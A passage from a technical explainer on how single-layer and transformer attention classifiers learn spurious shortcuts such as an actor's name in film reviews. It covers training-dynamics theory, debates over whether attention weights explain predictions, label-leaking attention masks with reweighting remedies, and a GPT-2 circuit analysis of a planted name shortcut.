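$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{yf}}.$$

The factor $g$ sets how strongly a text influences training. It is one half when $f=0$ and shrinks towards zero as the model classifies the text correctly with more confidence.

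### The first step counts words

The embeddings start as random vectors with $d$ entries. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so at the start all logits and scores are close to zero, every attention weight is about $1/T$ and $g$ is about one half for every text. Moving a token's embedding along $v$ then raises the output of each text in proportion to the number of times the token occurs in it. (It also shifts the attention weights, but that hardly matters while all the scores are near zero.) Positive texts pull the embedding one way along $v$ and negative texts pull it the other way. Averaged over $n$ texts, the pull is half of

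$$\alpha_s=\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{(X,y)} y\cdot(\text{number of times } s \text{ occurs in } X),$$

which Wu and colleagues call the average signed frequency of token $s$. It is the number of occurrences in positive texts minus the number in negative texts, divided by the number of tokens in the dataset. Their Lemma 4.1 gives the embedding after one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta_0$:

$$E_s^{1}=E_s^{0}+\frac{\eta_0}{2}\,\alpha_s\,v+\text{error}.$$

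The query $p$ moves only by an amount on the order of the error, because favouring one token over another does not reduce the loss until their scores differ.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 reviews of ten tokens each, half of them positive. "Superb" occurs in 60 positive reviews and 10 negative ones. The actor's name "Freeman" occurs in 80 positive reviews and no negative ones. Neither word occurs more than once in a review.

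| Token | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Signed frequency α |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 60 | 10 | (60 − 10) / 10,000 = 0.005 |
| Freeman | 80 | 0 | (80 − 0) / 10,000 = 0.008 |
| film | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The name's embedding moves 1.6 times as far towards "positive" as the embedding of "superb". The formula is the same for genuine and spurious words, so swapping the two words throughout the dataset would also swap their embeddings' updates.

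Being common also raises a token's signed frequency. Suppose "plot" occurs in 400 positive and 300 negative reviews. Only 57% of its occurrences are positive, but its signed frequency is 0.010, higher than that of "Freeman". The significance test that Gardner and colleagues used to find artifacts would rank the three words differently. With two equally common labels, the test statistic is the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum, which gives 8.9 for "Freeman", 6.0 for "superb" and 3.8 for "plot". Gradient descent does not correct for chance in this way, so a small accidental imbalance in a common word can initially move its embedding more than a strong association in a rarer one.

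The lemma guarantees only that the error is at most $11\,\eta_0\,d^{-1/4}$. For embeddings with 768 entries, the size used in the standard BERT model, this bound is about 500 times the name's own movement of $0.004\,\eta_0$. The typical error is probably much smaller than this worst-case bound, but the evidence for models of realistic size comes from experiments rather than the proof.

Wu and colleagues trained all the embeddings to convergence on IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews. Tokens that were more common in positive reviews got higher scores, and tokens strongly associated with either label got higher logits. The pattern was much the same in a two-layer version of the model, which fitted the training data far better. It also appeared in artificial data where they set the strength of each token's association themselves, from 55% to 98%. However, they removed every token with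 fewer than 50 occurrences from the real reviews, so the plots leave out the words whose associations are most likely to be accidental.

### Why attention then moves to those tokens

Once the scores differ, the model can reduce its loss by changing the attention weights. Raising the logit of token $i$ a little raises its own weight at the rate $q_i(1-q_i)$ and lowers each other weight $q_j$ at the rate $q_iq_j$. The output therefore changes at the rate

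$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}=q_i(1-q_i)s_i-\sum_{j\neq i}q_iq_js_j=q_i\,(s_i-f).$$

Multiplying by $y\,g$ gives the direction in which gradient descent pushes the logit:

$$-\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial a_i}=g\,q_i\,(y s_i-y f).$$

A token gains attention during training if its score favours the correct label more strongly than the output as a whole does. The changes in attention across a text's tokens sum to zero.

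The earlier example "Dull Freeman film" shows this mechanism correcting a mistake. The review is negative, but the scores of −2, +2 and 0, with weights of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, gave an output of 0.84. Without the common factor $g$, the push is +0.70 for "Dull", −0.77 for "Freeman" and +0.08 for "film", so training on this review moves attention away from the actor's name and onto the opinion word. Enough reviews like it would correct the shortcut, but in the thousand-review example the name never occurs in a negative review.

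A positive review from that set might contain "superb", "Freeman" and eight neutral words. If we ignore the random part and use a step size of 400, the first step gives "superb" a score of 1.0 and "Freeman" a score of 1.6. Attention is still uniform, so the output is 0.26.

| Token | Score | Push at uniform attention | Push once "Freeman" has a weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman | 1.6 | 0.1 × (1.6 − 0.26) = +0.134 | 0.6 × (1.6 − 1.06) = +0.324 |
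| superb | 1.0 | 0.1 × (1.0 − 0.26) = +0.074 | 0.1 × (1.0 − 1.06) = −0.006 |
| each neutral word | 0 | 0.1 × (0 − 0.26) = −0.026 | 0.0375 × (0 − 1.06) = −0.040 |

At first both words gain attention at the expense of the neutral ones, but the name gains 1.8 times as fast. Its lead then widens because the push is proportional to the weight a token already has. The last column shows a later stage, when the name has 60% of the attention and "superb" still has 10%. The output is now 1.06, higher than the score of "superb", so the word lowers the average and starts to lose attention even though it is still correct evidence for the correct label.

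That loss applies only to reviews that contain both words. Reviews with "superb" but no actor's name still raise its logit, so the net effect depends on how often the two words occur together. In ordinary training the scores would also keep changing, which this example leaves out.

### Where attention ends up

To find out where this process leads, Wu and colleagues froze the token embeddings after the first step and let $p$ train indefinitely. Their Theorem 4.3 makes the strong assumption that every text contains exactly one token that occurs with only one label in the whole dataset, and that all its other tokens occur equally often with both. The length of $p$ then grows without limit. If the direction of $p$ converges, which they assume rather than prove, the token that occurs with only one label has the highest logit in every text, possibly tied with others.

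The length keeps growing because the logistic loss never reaches zero, so a bigger gap between the logits always lowers it further. In a text of ten tokens, a token whose logit is 2 higher than each of the other nine gets 45% of the attention. With a gap of 5 it gets 94%, and with a gap of 10 it gets more than 99.9%.

Many directions of $p$ would pick out the same tokens. Training settles on the one that separates them from the rest by the widest margin, found by solving

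$$\min_p \|p\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad p^\top(E_s-E_{s'})\ge 1$$

for every selected token $s$ and every unselected token $s'$ in the same text. This is the problem that a support vector machine solves, a classic method that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Here the two classes are the tokens to attend to and the tokens to ignore. The theorem leaves open whether some neutral tokens tie for the highest logit. Wu and colleagues prove that the solution cannot select every token, and that it selects no neutral ones if doing without them gives a clearly wider margin.

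The thousand-review example does not satisfy the assumption, since "superb" occurs with both labels. The theorem also requires a step size of at least $4n^2T^2$ and an embedding dimension that grows with the sixteenth power of the step size. For 1,000 reviews of ten tokens, this means roughly $10^{153}$ entries per embedding. The theorem is best read as a description of where training tends to lead, and it applies equally to shortcuts. In a dataset where the one-sided tokens were all actors' names, attention would select a name in every review, and the names would be the paper's "important tokens".

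Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, found that attention can quickly start to locate tokens that correlate with the label. In their data, positive texts contain a faint signal in a few randomly placed tokens, and negative texts are pure noise. Two gradient steps were enough to turn the query partly towards the signal. They also showed that, for the best possible attention classifier to make almost no errors on very long texts, the signal's strength needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length, while the best linear classifier needs it to grow with the square root. The same advantage could help attention pick out a spurious token, such as an actor's name in a long review, since it is also rare and can appear anywhere.

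### The earlier two-stage account

Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, had already described this order of events in LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word and were common before transformers. In their account, which mainly concerns machine translation, the network first learns from co-occurrence alone which output word each input word translates to. Attention then moves to the input words that translate to the correct output. A binary classifier can be treated as a translator that outputs a single word with two possible values. For texts of equal length, their formula for how fast a word's association grows at the start of training then reduces to a multiple of the signed frequency.

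They tested the account by training a classifier with its attention fixed at uniform. For each word, they computed the probability this classifier would assign to the correct label if it attended to that word alone. Then they trained the same classifier normally and checked how often its most-attended word was among the top 5% by this measure. They also trained only the attention layer of a randomly initialised network, keeping the rest frozen, and compared the result with the attention learned in normal training.

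| Dataset | Chance | Word associations learned under uniform attention | Attention learned with the rest frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 5% | 53% | 9% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 6% | 52% | 15% |
| 20 Newsgroups (topics) | 5% | 65% | 19% |
| AG News (topics) | 6% | 39% | 17% |
| SST (film reviews) | 8% | 20% | 14% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 6% | 18% | 8% |

The word associations form without help from attention, which does not develop normally without them. Both columns use the training step with the highest agreement, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. But 53% is higher than it sounds, because even two ordinary training runs do not agree perfectly. On IMDB, a second run agreed that well with the first only once it had reached 87% accuracy, close to its final 90%. The results for SST and Yelp are much weaker, and they give little support to the claim that early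 word associations explain most of the attention there.

A copying task gives more striking evidence. The network had to reproduce its input, which was always the same 40 words in a new order. Every input word therefore occurred equally often with every output word, so co-occurrence counts could not show which words matched. Snell and colleagues predicted that attention would have trouble starting to learn, and the network did sometimes fail, although it could represent the solution. When each input instead had 40 words drawn from a set of 60, the network learned the task in all 20 runs. Adding heads also helped, since with eight heads the network could learn if just one happened to have a good starting point.

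Some genuine features, such as who paid whom in a HANS sentence, cannot be detected from word counts. If the two-stage account is right, training increases attention to shortcuts such as an actor's name or an overused "nobody" from the first step, but does not increase attention to these genuine features early on.

Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are not quite true. One is that the network's representation of a word contains information about that word only. In a toy task where the label depended on a single keyword, this was roughly true at the start of training, but after long training with uniform attention, the last position in the text had become the best predictor of the label. Attention that favours the most predictive position would then point to the wrong word.

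### A shortcut does not need attention

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, analysed almost the same model as Wu and colleagues, but also trained the output vector and divided the logits by an adjustable number $\lambda$. They call a token's score its "polarity score" and its logit its "attention score". Their equations contain the same difference between a token's score and the output of the whole text, and this difference tends to raise the logits of both positive and negative tokens. Another term can interfere by pushing the logits of positive and negative tokens in opposite directions. This term depends on how far the query and the output vector point in the same direction, and it matters more relative to the other terms as $\lambda$ increases.

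The experiments fit the analysis. With $\lambda=10$, tokens associated with either label generally had higher logits than neutral tokens on three datasets. With $\lambda=100$ on SST, the positive tokens had lower logits than the neutral ones, so attention no longer favoured the words that predicted the label. Accuracy barely changed, from 82.2% to 81.2%, because dividing by 100 made the attention weights nearly equal and the classifier averaged the scores. Only a very small $\lambda$ reduced accuracy substantially, to 55.3% at $\lambda=0.001$.

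A shortcut can therefore work through the scores alone. If the name's score is 1.6 and attention is uniform, the name still adds 0.16 to the classifier's output for every ten-token review that contains it. Flattening the attention weakens the shortcut in texts where the name received most of the attention, but the learned association remains.

Associations can also form in a transformer's feed-forward network. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) analyses a one-layer model on a task where the correct answer appears in the context but a noise token competes with it. The feed-forward weights learned the association with the noise token first, while attention was still close to uniform.

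### How one token can attract attention from all the others

In the models so far, only the classification token has a query. In a transformer layer every token has one, which makes the length of each key important. The dot product of a query and a key is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A longer query makes its own token's attention more concentrated, while a longer key increases the attention its token gets from every query pointing in roughly the same direction. In the "Dull Freeman film" example, doubling the length of the key for "Freeman" without changing its direction would raise the token's attention weight from 0.665 to 0.936.

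*QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén et al., 2026) argues that training can make this worse. If a token's information helps to reduce the loss, its key tends to grow, and so do the queries that use it, because each query's update is a combination of the keys and each key's update is a combination of the queries. Attention then becomes more concentrated. The gradients that pass through attention are proportional to the attention weights, so tokens that receive little attention contribute less to learning. When the useful token is a shortcut, the model has trouble unlearning it.

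A toy task demonstrated how attention can learn to favour an easy clue over a general rule. Each input is a sequence of vectors, one of which contains the answer and always comes from a different distribution than the rest. A model can therefore solve every example by finding the odd one out. In about half of the examples, the answer vector also lies close to a particular fixed vector, which is easier to detect. Models that relied on this easier clue reached 50% to 80% accuracy in training but only about 20% to 40% in the test, while models that learned the general rule scored above 90% on both. With standard attention, a common failure was that the key vectors of answers with the easy clue kept growing longer during training.

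QUEST rescales every key to length 1 and leaves the queries alone, so each token can still concentrate its own attention but no key can attract more by growing longer. Models trained with QUEST learned the general rule in 58% of runs across a range of training settings, the best overall rate of the methods compared. Rescaling both the queries and the keys almost never worked, and those models often learned nothing, apparently because vector length was part of the clue. This toy task uses continuous vectors instead of words, and most of the other experiments are on images, where the gains are small (for example, 73.4% instead of 72.6% on ImageNet with a small model). The toy task shows that growth in key length can keep a model relying on a shortcut, but it is unclear how often this happens in text classifiers.

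### How a shortcut can hold back the real feature

A shortcut would do less harm if the model later learned the real feature too, but it may not. Take the four reviews that Schwartz and Stanovsky used to argue against balancing ("very good", "not bad", "very bad" and "not good"). Each word appears in one positive and one negative review, so its signed frequency is zero. If one of the positive reviews also contains an actor's name, the name is the only token that the first training step moves towards a label.

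The one-layer classifier cannot learn the real rule. Its output has the same sign as $\sum_i e^{a_i}s_i$, which is a sum of one fixed contribution per word. The rule requires this sum to be positive for "very good" and "not bad", and negative for "very bad" and "not good". Both pairs of phrases contain the same four words, so the contributions of those words would have to add up to both more than zero and less than zero, which is impossible. Attention in this model can change how much each word counts, but it cannot make the effect of one word depend on another.

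A network with a hidden layer can represent such a rule, but LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a shortcut can stop it from learning one. The network they studied has two ordinary layers and no attention, and its input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number is informative alone. The third number is the shortcut, and it equals the label except in a small share $\lambda$ of the examples (a different quantity from the $\lambda$ of Sun and Lu). The remaining numbers are noise.

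The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. As it becomes confident about examples where the shortcut works, their gradients shrink and learning slows while the real feature is still weak. By the end, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with an amount of data that, up to minor factors, would have been enough to learn the XOR rule if the shortcut had been absent.

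The one-layer attention model uses the same loss, so a review's influence on training again shrinks as the model classifies it more confidently and correctly. When the name alone raises the model's output for a positive review to 3, the factor $g$ is 0.047, about a tenth of its starting value. The review then has about a tenth of its initial influence on the embedding of "superb".

The proof requires the share of exceptions to approach zero as $d$ grows. If the share stays constant, preliminary evidence from LaBonte and Muthukumar suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule too, while keeping the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. Exceptions to the overlap rule in MNLI are probably too common for the theorem to be a good guide. The word "nobody" in SNLI, which has 13 exceptions, comes closer to meeting the proof's condition.

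### What is still unproved for deep, pretrained models

Most of these derivations start from random or zero weights, but practitioners usually start from a pretrained model, in which "superb" already has an embedding similar to those of "excellent" and "wonderful". This similarity probably affects what attention learns. In Sun and Lu's equations, the update to a token's score includes the dot products of its embedding with those of other tokens, so similar tokens push each other's scores in the same direction. That could give opinion words an advantage over a single actor's name, but it could also spread a shortcut from one name to others that the training set never linked to a label. Sun and Lu trained their embeddings from scratch and left the effect of pretraining to future work.

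Pretraining also leads attention to favour certain tokens. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, studied a one-layer transformer that learns to predict the next token. The embeddings changed first while attention stayed almost frozen, as in the classifiers. Attention then focused on the most frequent tokens. As attention grew stronger, it changed the embeddings in a way that weakened this focus, and the cycle repeated as the model learned to distinguish rarer tokens. They saw similar cycles when they trained on Wikipedia text and on simple children's stories. An early preference in attention can therefore fade. It is unknown whether a preference for tokens that predict a label would also fade, because the preference in this study depends on how common a token is.

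Deep models are harder to analyse because their upper layers work on positions that already mix information from several words. "Freeman" therefore has no fixed score or logit in those layers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only single-token frequencies. They conjecture, without proof, that the early layers of a deep model combine tokens into short groups and that the later layers classify by how often each group occurs with a label. If so, signed frequency would apply to phrases and perhaps to patterns such as word overlap.

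*Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a proof for combinations. It trains the query, key and value matrices together with a linear layer on top, using texts that are positive only if they contain both of two target words. Training again has two stages. The linear layer first learns to classify every training text correctly while attention hardly changes, and then attention between the two target words grows. A filler word that occurs in every text also acquires a negative score, although it is equally common with both labels, because something has to cancel out a target word that occurs alone. But the task is easier than XOR, because 75% of the texts that contain a given target word are positive, so counting single words already gives training a good start.

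Practitioners also tend to use optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradient of each parameter, so the first update need not be proportional to signed frequency even in a one-layer model. A real layer has a dozen or more heads with separate queries and keys, and none of these proofs show whether a shortcut would end up in a few heads or in all of them.

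## What attention weights and attention heads reveal about a shortcut

In the toy review "Dull Freeman film", the actor's name had two thirds of the attention and tipped the output towards "positive". Anyone who looked at the weights would have noticed the shortcut. Researchers often inspect trained classifiers this way, using a heatmap that shades each word by its attention weight. But a heatmap leaves out the tokens' scores. Changing parts of the network and observing what happens to the prediction gives stronger evidence.

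### Whether a high weight shows that a token is used

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in the output when they deleted the word. Most of their models were LSTMs that read the text in both directions, with one attention layer on top. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank the words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.44 on IMDB film reviews. On newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, it was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other better than either did with attention, although *Order in the Court* (2021) argues that explanation methods generally tend to disagree.

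A simpler model that does not mix information between words reached a τ of about 0.67 on IMDB. That figure overstates how well attention agrees with the gradients, because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while computing the gradients, and in a model without mixing, each word's gradient then contains its attention weight as a factor.

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained models and left everything else alone. In one negative review, "waste" had a large weight, and the model gave the review a 1% probability of being positive. Very different weights that highlighted "was" gave the same 1%. Shuffling the weights at random typically moved the output by only 0.006. When the task was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, however, changing the weights on positive cases did change the predictions. They suspect that a few words in those notes identify the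 diagnosis almost with certainty. An actor's name that occurs with only one label is a similarly strong clue, so an attention heatmap may be more reliable for strong shortcuts than for ordinary evidence.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that substituting other attention weights after training is not a fair test, because training fits the attention layer and the rest of the model to each other. The classifier also combines all the tokens in a review, 179 on average for IMDB, into a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending to different words, and found that this was also possible. On IMDB, one such model had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, although its attention differed from the original's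 by 0.615 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69.

Those alternative weights were much less useful in another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter took a simpler network, which processes each word in isolation, and made it average the words using weights from the first model. Its F1 score on IMDB was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. So the original weights contain information about which words predict the label.

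The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that very different attention weights can support the same predictions, so one heatmap cannot be treated as the only explanation. Their test also cannot separate shortcuts from genuine evidence, because an actor's name that predicts the label would help the simpler network just as "superb" would.

Combining a token's attention weight with its gradient indicates the token's importance better than the weight alone. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith found this in 2019 by removing tokens according to different importance rankings and observing how soon the prediction flipped. This makes sense in the one-layer classifier, where the gradient of the output with respect to a token's weight is the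 token's score. Multiplying the weight by the gradient therefore gives the token's contribution, which is −0.49 for "Dull", +1.33 for "Freeman" and 0 for "film".

### Weights that encode the label

Even that product can mislead if the pattern of weights itself encodes the label. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example, in which an attention layer highlights the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The layers above it can then classify a review by which end has the weight, whatever the two words are. The paper calls this a combinatorial shortcut. It can arise because the query that sets the weights may contain information about the entire text, which lets the attention layer compute the label first and then encode it in the weights. Training creates this association, whereas a correlation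 between an actor's name and a label already exists in the data.

To show that this happens, they trained classifiers on IMDB with the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" added to every review, so the presence of these tokens carried no information about the label. The query encoded the whole review, but attention could go only to the four added tokens and the review's first five. The encoder after the attention layer was either a sum of the weighted tokens (pooling) or an RCNN, a network that takes token order into account. The table gives the average share of attention on each added token over ten runs, measured on the training set.

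| Encoder | Correct label | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Positive | 68.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 68.3% |
| Pooling | Negative | 0.1% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 18.5% | 93.5% |
| RCNN | Positive | 16.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 17.0% |
| RCNN | Negative | 1.3% | 20.2% | 50.4% | 13.3% | 85.2% |

Equal weights would have put 44% of the attention on the four tokens. With pooling, the share was 68.3% for positive reviews and 93.5% for negative ones, and almost all of the weight in positive reviews went to "A". Each token was associated with the same class in different runs, probably because the pretrained embeddings, which stayed fixed, are slightly asymmetric. "A" is a little closer to "good" than to "bad", and the other three are a little closer to "bad". Shifting weight from "A" to "B" therefore moves the sum towards "negative", even though neither token means anything.

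The set-up makes this behaviour more likely because the model could attend only to the first five words of a review, which seldom reveal the verdict. The experiment shows that combinatorial shortcuts can occur, but not how common they are in classifiers that can attend to every word. They would be a serious problem for anyone using a heatmap to search for spurious tokens, because a model could use an actor's name when computing the query but put its attention on a comma, and the heatmap would not highlight the name.

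### Making the weights independent of the label

Bai and colleagues describe the problem as a badly designed experiment. The layers above the attention layer have to learn what each combination of a text and its mask (the set of attention weights for that text) implies about the label. A randomised trial would assign masks independently of the text, but the attention layer assigns them according to the text, and so indirectly according to the label. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that uranium mining is harmless because miners live as long as other people, when only strong people become miners.

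Their first remedy is to train the upper layers with random masks, freeze those layers, and then train only the attention layer. The upper layers never learn a code, so the attention layer gains nothing from using one.

The second remedy keeps ordinary masks but gives each example a weight in the loss. Let $P$ be the distribution of texts $x$, labels $y$ and masks $m$ that occurs in training. Let $Q$ be an imaginary distribution in which masks are unrelated to labels, and let $S=1$ mean that an example from $Q$ gets into the training data. The derivation makes four assumptions:

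1. The training data consist of the selected examples: $P(\cdot)=Q(\cdot\mid S=1)$.
2. In $Q$, the mask gives no information about the label: $Q(y\mid m)=Q(y)$.
3. Selection depends only on the label and the mask, and every combination has some chance: $Q(S=1\mid x,y,m)=Q(S=1\mid y,m)>0$.
4. Selection does not change how common each label and each mask is: $P(y)=Q(y)$ and $P(m)=Q(m)$.

Bayes' rule and these assumptions give

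$$P(y\mid m)=\frac{Q(S=1\mid y,m)\,Q(y\mid m)}{Q(S=1\mid m)}=\frac{Q(S=1\mid y,m)\,Q(y)}{Q(S=1)}.$$

Dividing $P(y)$, which equals $Q(y)$, by this expression gives the weight

$$w=\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid m)}=\frac{Q(S=1)}{Q(S=1\mid y,m)}.$$

The first and third assumptions imply that $P(x,y,m)=Q(x,y,m)\,Q(S=1\mid y,m)/Q(S=1)$, which equals $Q(x,y,m)/w$, so multiplying each example's loss by $w$ turns the average loss under $P$ into the average loss under $Q$.

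Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but 90% are positive among those whose mask highlights "A". A positive review with that mask gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a negative one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Among 100 such reviews, the 90 positive ones have a total weight of 50, and so do the 10 negative ones, so highlighting "A" no longer predicts whether a review is positive. This is a form of inverse propensity weighting, which other remedies apply to words instead of masks.

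If highlighting "A" identified positive reviews perfectly, there would be no negative reviews with that highlight to weight up, and the third assumption would fail. That assumption is doubtful anyway, because the attention layer sets the mask from the whole text, not just the label. The probabilities $P(y\mid m)$ also change as the attention layer is trained, so Bai and colleagues train a second classifier alongside the model to keep estimating them. Random masks avoid these assumptions but are inefficient, because there are so many possible masks and most are useless.

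Both remedies reduced the share of attention on the four added tokens in most cases.

| Encoder | Correct label | Ordinary training | Random masks first | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Positive | 68.3% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| Pooling | Negative | 93.5% | 20.6% | 6.7% |
| RCNN | Positive | 17.0% | 2.6% | 20.5% |
| RCNN | Negative | 85.2% | 15.7% | 20.8% |

The exception is weighting with the RCNN encoder, where the share for positive reviews rose from 17.0% to 20.5%. But the total is a poor measure of whether the weights still encode the label. After weighting, the RCNN's attention was nearly the same for both classes, with "C" receiving 10.3% in positive reviews and 12.5% in negative ones, compared with 0.1% and 50.4% without weighting. The tokens still received attention, but its distribution was now only weakly related to the label. The pooling model's attention still encoded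 more of the label after random masking, with "C" receiving 2.3% in positive reviews and 20.2% in negative ones.

Bai and colleagues also applied the remedies to L2X, a method that explains another classifier by selecting a few words from each text. If the selection is good, the classifier will make the same prediction from those words alone. With ten words per IMDB review, it did so 89.2% of the time. Agreement fell to 48.8% when L2X also received the classifier's prediction as input, although the extra information should have helped. L2X then tended to select words such as "and". The network that L2X trains alongside the selector can learn which prediction such words stand for, but the original classifier cannot. Training first with random masks raised agreement to 97.1%, and weighting raised it to 94.3%. On images of handwritten digits, weighting raised agreement from 94.9% to 99.8%, while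 random masks reduced it to 66.3%. Bai and colleagues suggest that random masks did worse on digits because a few random pixels seldom reveal the digit, whereas a few random words often reveal a review's sentiment.

### How GPT-2 processes an actor's name

A transformer has many attention heads, so a heatmap of one head or an average over all of them may miss the part that matters. Eshuijs and colleagues looked for the heads responsible for a shortcut they had planted. Their dataset, ActorCorr, consists of IMDB reviews cut to two sentences each, around an actor's name where possible. They replaced the actor's name with one particular name (the positive name) in some positive training reviews, and with another (the negative name) in some negative ones. In most experiments the frequency was 72 out of 24,862 training reviews, or about 0.3% (the paper prints 0.03% in one place, which does not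 fit the count). About 10,000 test reviews came in three versions, with the original name, the positive name and the negative name.

GPT-2 was trained to answer a prompt that offers "A" for negative and "B" for positive. Averaged over four pairs of actors, accuracy on positive reviews was 84.1% with the original name and 54.3% with the negative name. On negative reviews, it fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the positive name. The mean of the two losses, 33.1 percentage points, measures how strong the shortcut is. The loss varied a lot between pairs, ranging from 24 to 51 points on negative reviews alone. When a name occurred in 1% of the reviews, the models misclassified nearly every review that contained a misleading name. A name that occurred in only 0.1% of the reviews, and had the matching label only 80% of the time, still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

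To locate the shortcut inside the network, they split the vector at the last position, before the final normalisation, into what each head and each feed-forward layer had added to it. For each contribution $z$ they computed a logit difference,

$$\text{LD}(z)=z\cdot(u_{\text{neg}}-u_{\text{pos}}),$$

where $u_{\text{neg}}$ and $u_{\text{pos}}$ are the vectors with which GPT-2 scores the two answers. A positive value favours "negative".

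A contribution of this kind shows what a component adds to the output, but not whether the actor's name is the reason. For that they used path patching, which takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a positive review that contains the negative name.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same length and gender, and store the output of every component.
3. Run it on the first version again, but replace one component's output with the stored one, and let the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the final output.

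If the logit difference changes in the third run, the component was passing information about the name along that path. Three heads near the top of the network had the largest direct effects, averaged over 200 reviews. The strongest was head 2 in layer 11, the last layer (GPT-2's layers are numbered from 0), followed by heads 10 and 6 in layer 10. Eshuijs and colleagues call them label heads. The strongest put more attention on the negative name than on random names, so in this case the weights did point to the shortcut. No feed-forward layer had a sizeable direct effect.

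A second round of patching, with the label heads as the destination, traced their input mainly to the first feed-forward layer. Probably this layer looks up features of the name at the name's position, and the label heads later copy label information from there to the last position. Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a decision made before the model has processed the whole review. The heads operate at the last position, where the whole review is available, but because of GPT-2's left-to-right mask, the information they copy from the name's position cannot reflect anything that comes later, such as "but I fell asleep".

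They then measured how much of the shortcut's effect this circuit explains. They ran the model on reviews containing a random name and replaced only the circuit's activations with those for the negative name. On positive reviews, having the negative name in the text had lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, and the circuit's activations alone lowered it by 11.0, about 57% of the effect. On negative reviews, the name had raised accuracy by 16.6 points, and the circuit's activations alone raised it by 11.4, or 69%. So a substantial part of the effect comes from outside the circuit.

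The circuit was also less clear-cut in other models. Head 2 in layer 11 remained among the top three for the other pairs of actors, but the other two heads changed, and at some other shortcut frequencies it dropped out of the top three. Rarer shortcuts involved more components, and at low frequencies the most important head hardly distinguished the planted name from random names. Searching for a few conspicuous heads will therefore work best on shortcuts that are common enough to find by counting words.

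### Scoring tokens through the label heads

Eshuijs and colleagues turned the circuit into a method for scoring tokens, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It first selects the set $\mathcal{H}$ of heads whose output at the last position $T$ has a large logit difference in either direction. The score of the token at position $i$ is then

$$\text{HTA}(i)=\sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal{H}}A^{l,h}_{T,i}\cdot\text{LD}\left(x_i^{l-1}W_{VO}^{l,h}\right).$$

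Here $A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives the token, and $x_i^{l-1}$ is the token's representation as it enters the layer. The matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ converts that representation into what the head would add to the last position if it attended only to this token. As in the toy example, the formula multiplies an attention weight by a score, then sums the products over the heads that push towards a label.

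They compared HTA with two standard methods. LIME makes many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the predictions, while Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Each method scored the names in 1,000 positive reviews, once with the negative name and once with a random one, to test whether the scores could separate the two. HTA and LIME ranked the names about equally well, and both did better than Integrated Gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two groups relative to their spread, which makes it easier to set a threshold without labelled examples. It also needs only one run of the model per review, while LIME needed at least 1,000.

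The comparison is tilted toward HTA, since its designers derived it from the same kind of shortcut in the same model. On reviews without a planted name, HTA and LIME had the same number of known sentiment words in their top five, almost twice as many as Integrated Gradients. HTA was better at finding ratings such as "4/10", a shortcut that occurs naturally in IMDB, but in one negative review it gave its highest score to the end of the director's name, "Tarantino". HTA also scores positions rather than words, so if the model has collected the meaning of a sentence at its full stop, HTA will highlight the full stop, even though the model may have processed the sentence properly.

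### Switching off the heads, and what later layers do about it

If a few heads carry the shortcut, switching them off (ablation) should weaken it. Eshuijs and colleagues ablated the label heads without retraining and reduced the average loss caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6. The "before" figures below come from subtracting the changes they report.

| Correct label | Name in the review | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
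|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive name | 97.7% | 89.4% |
| Positive | Original name | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | Negative name | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative | Positive name | 31.6% | 61.8% |
| Negative | Original name | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | Negative name | 88.7% | 74.8% |

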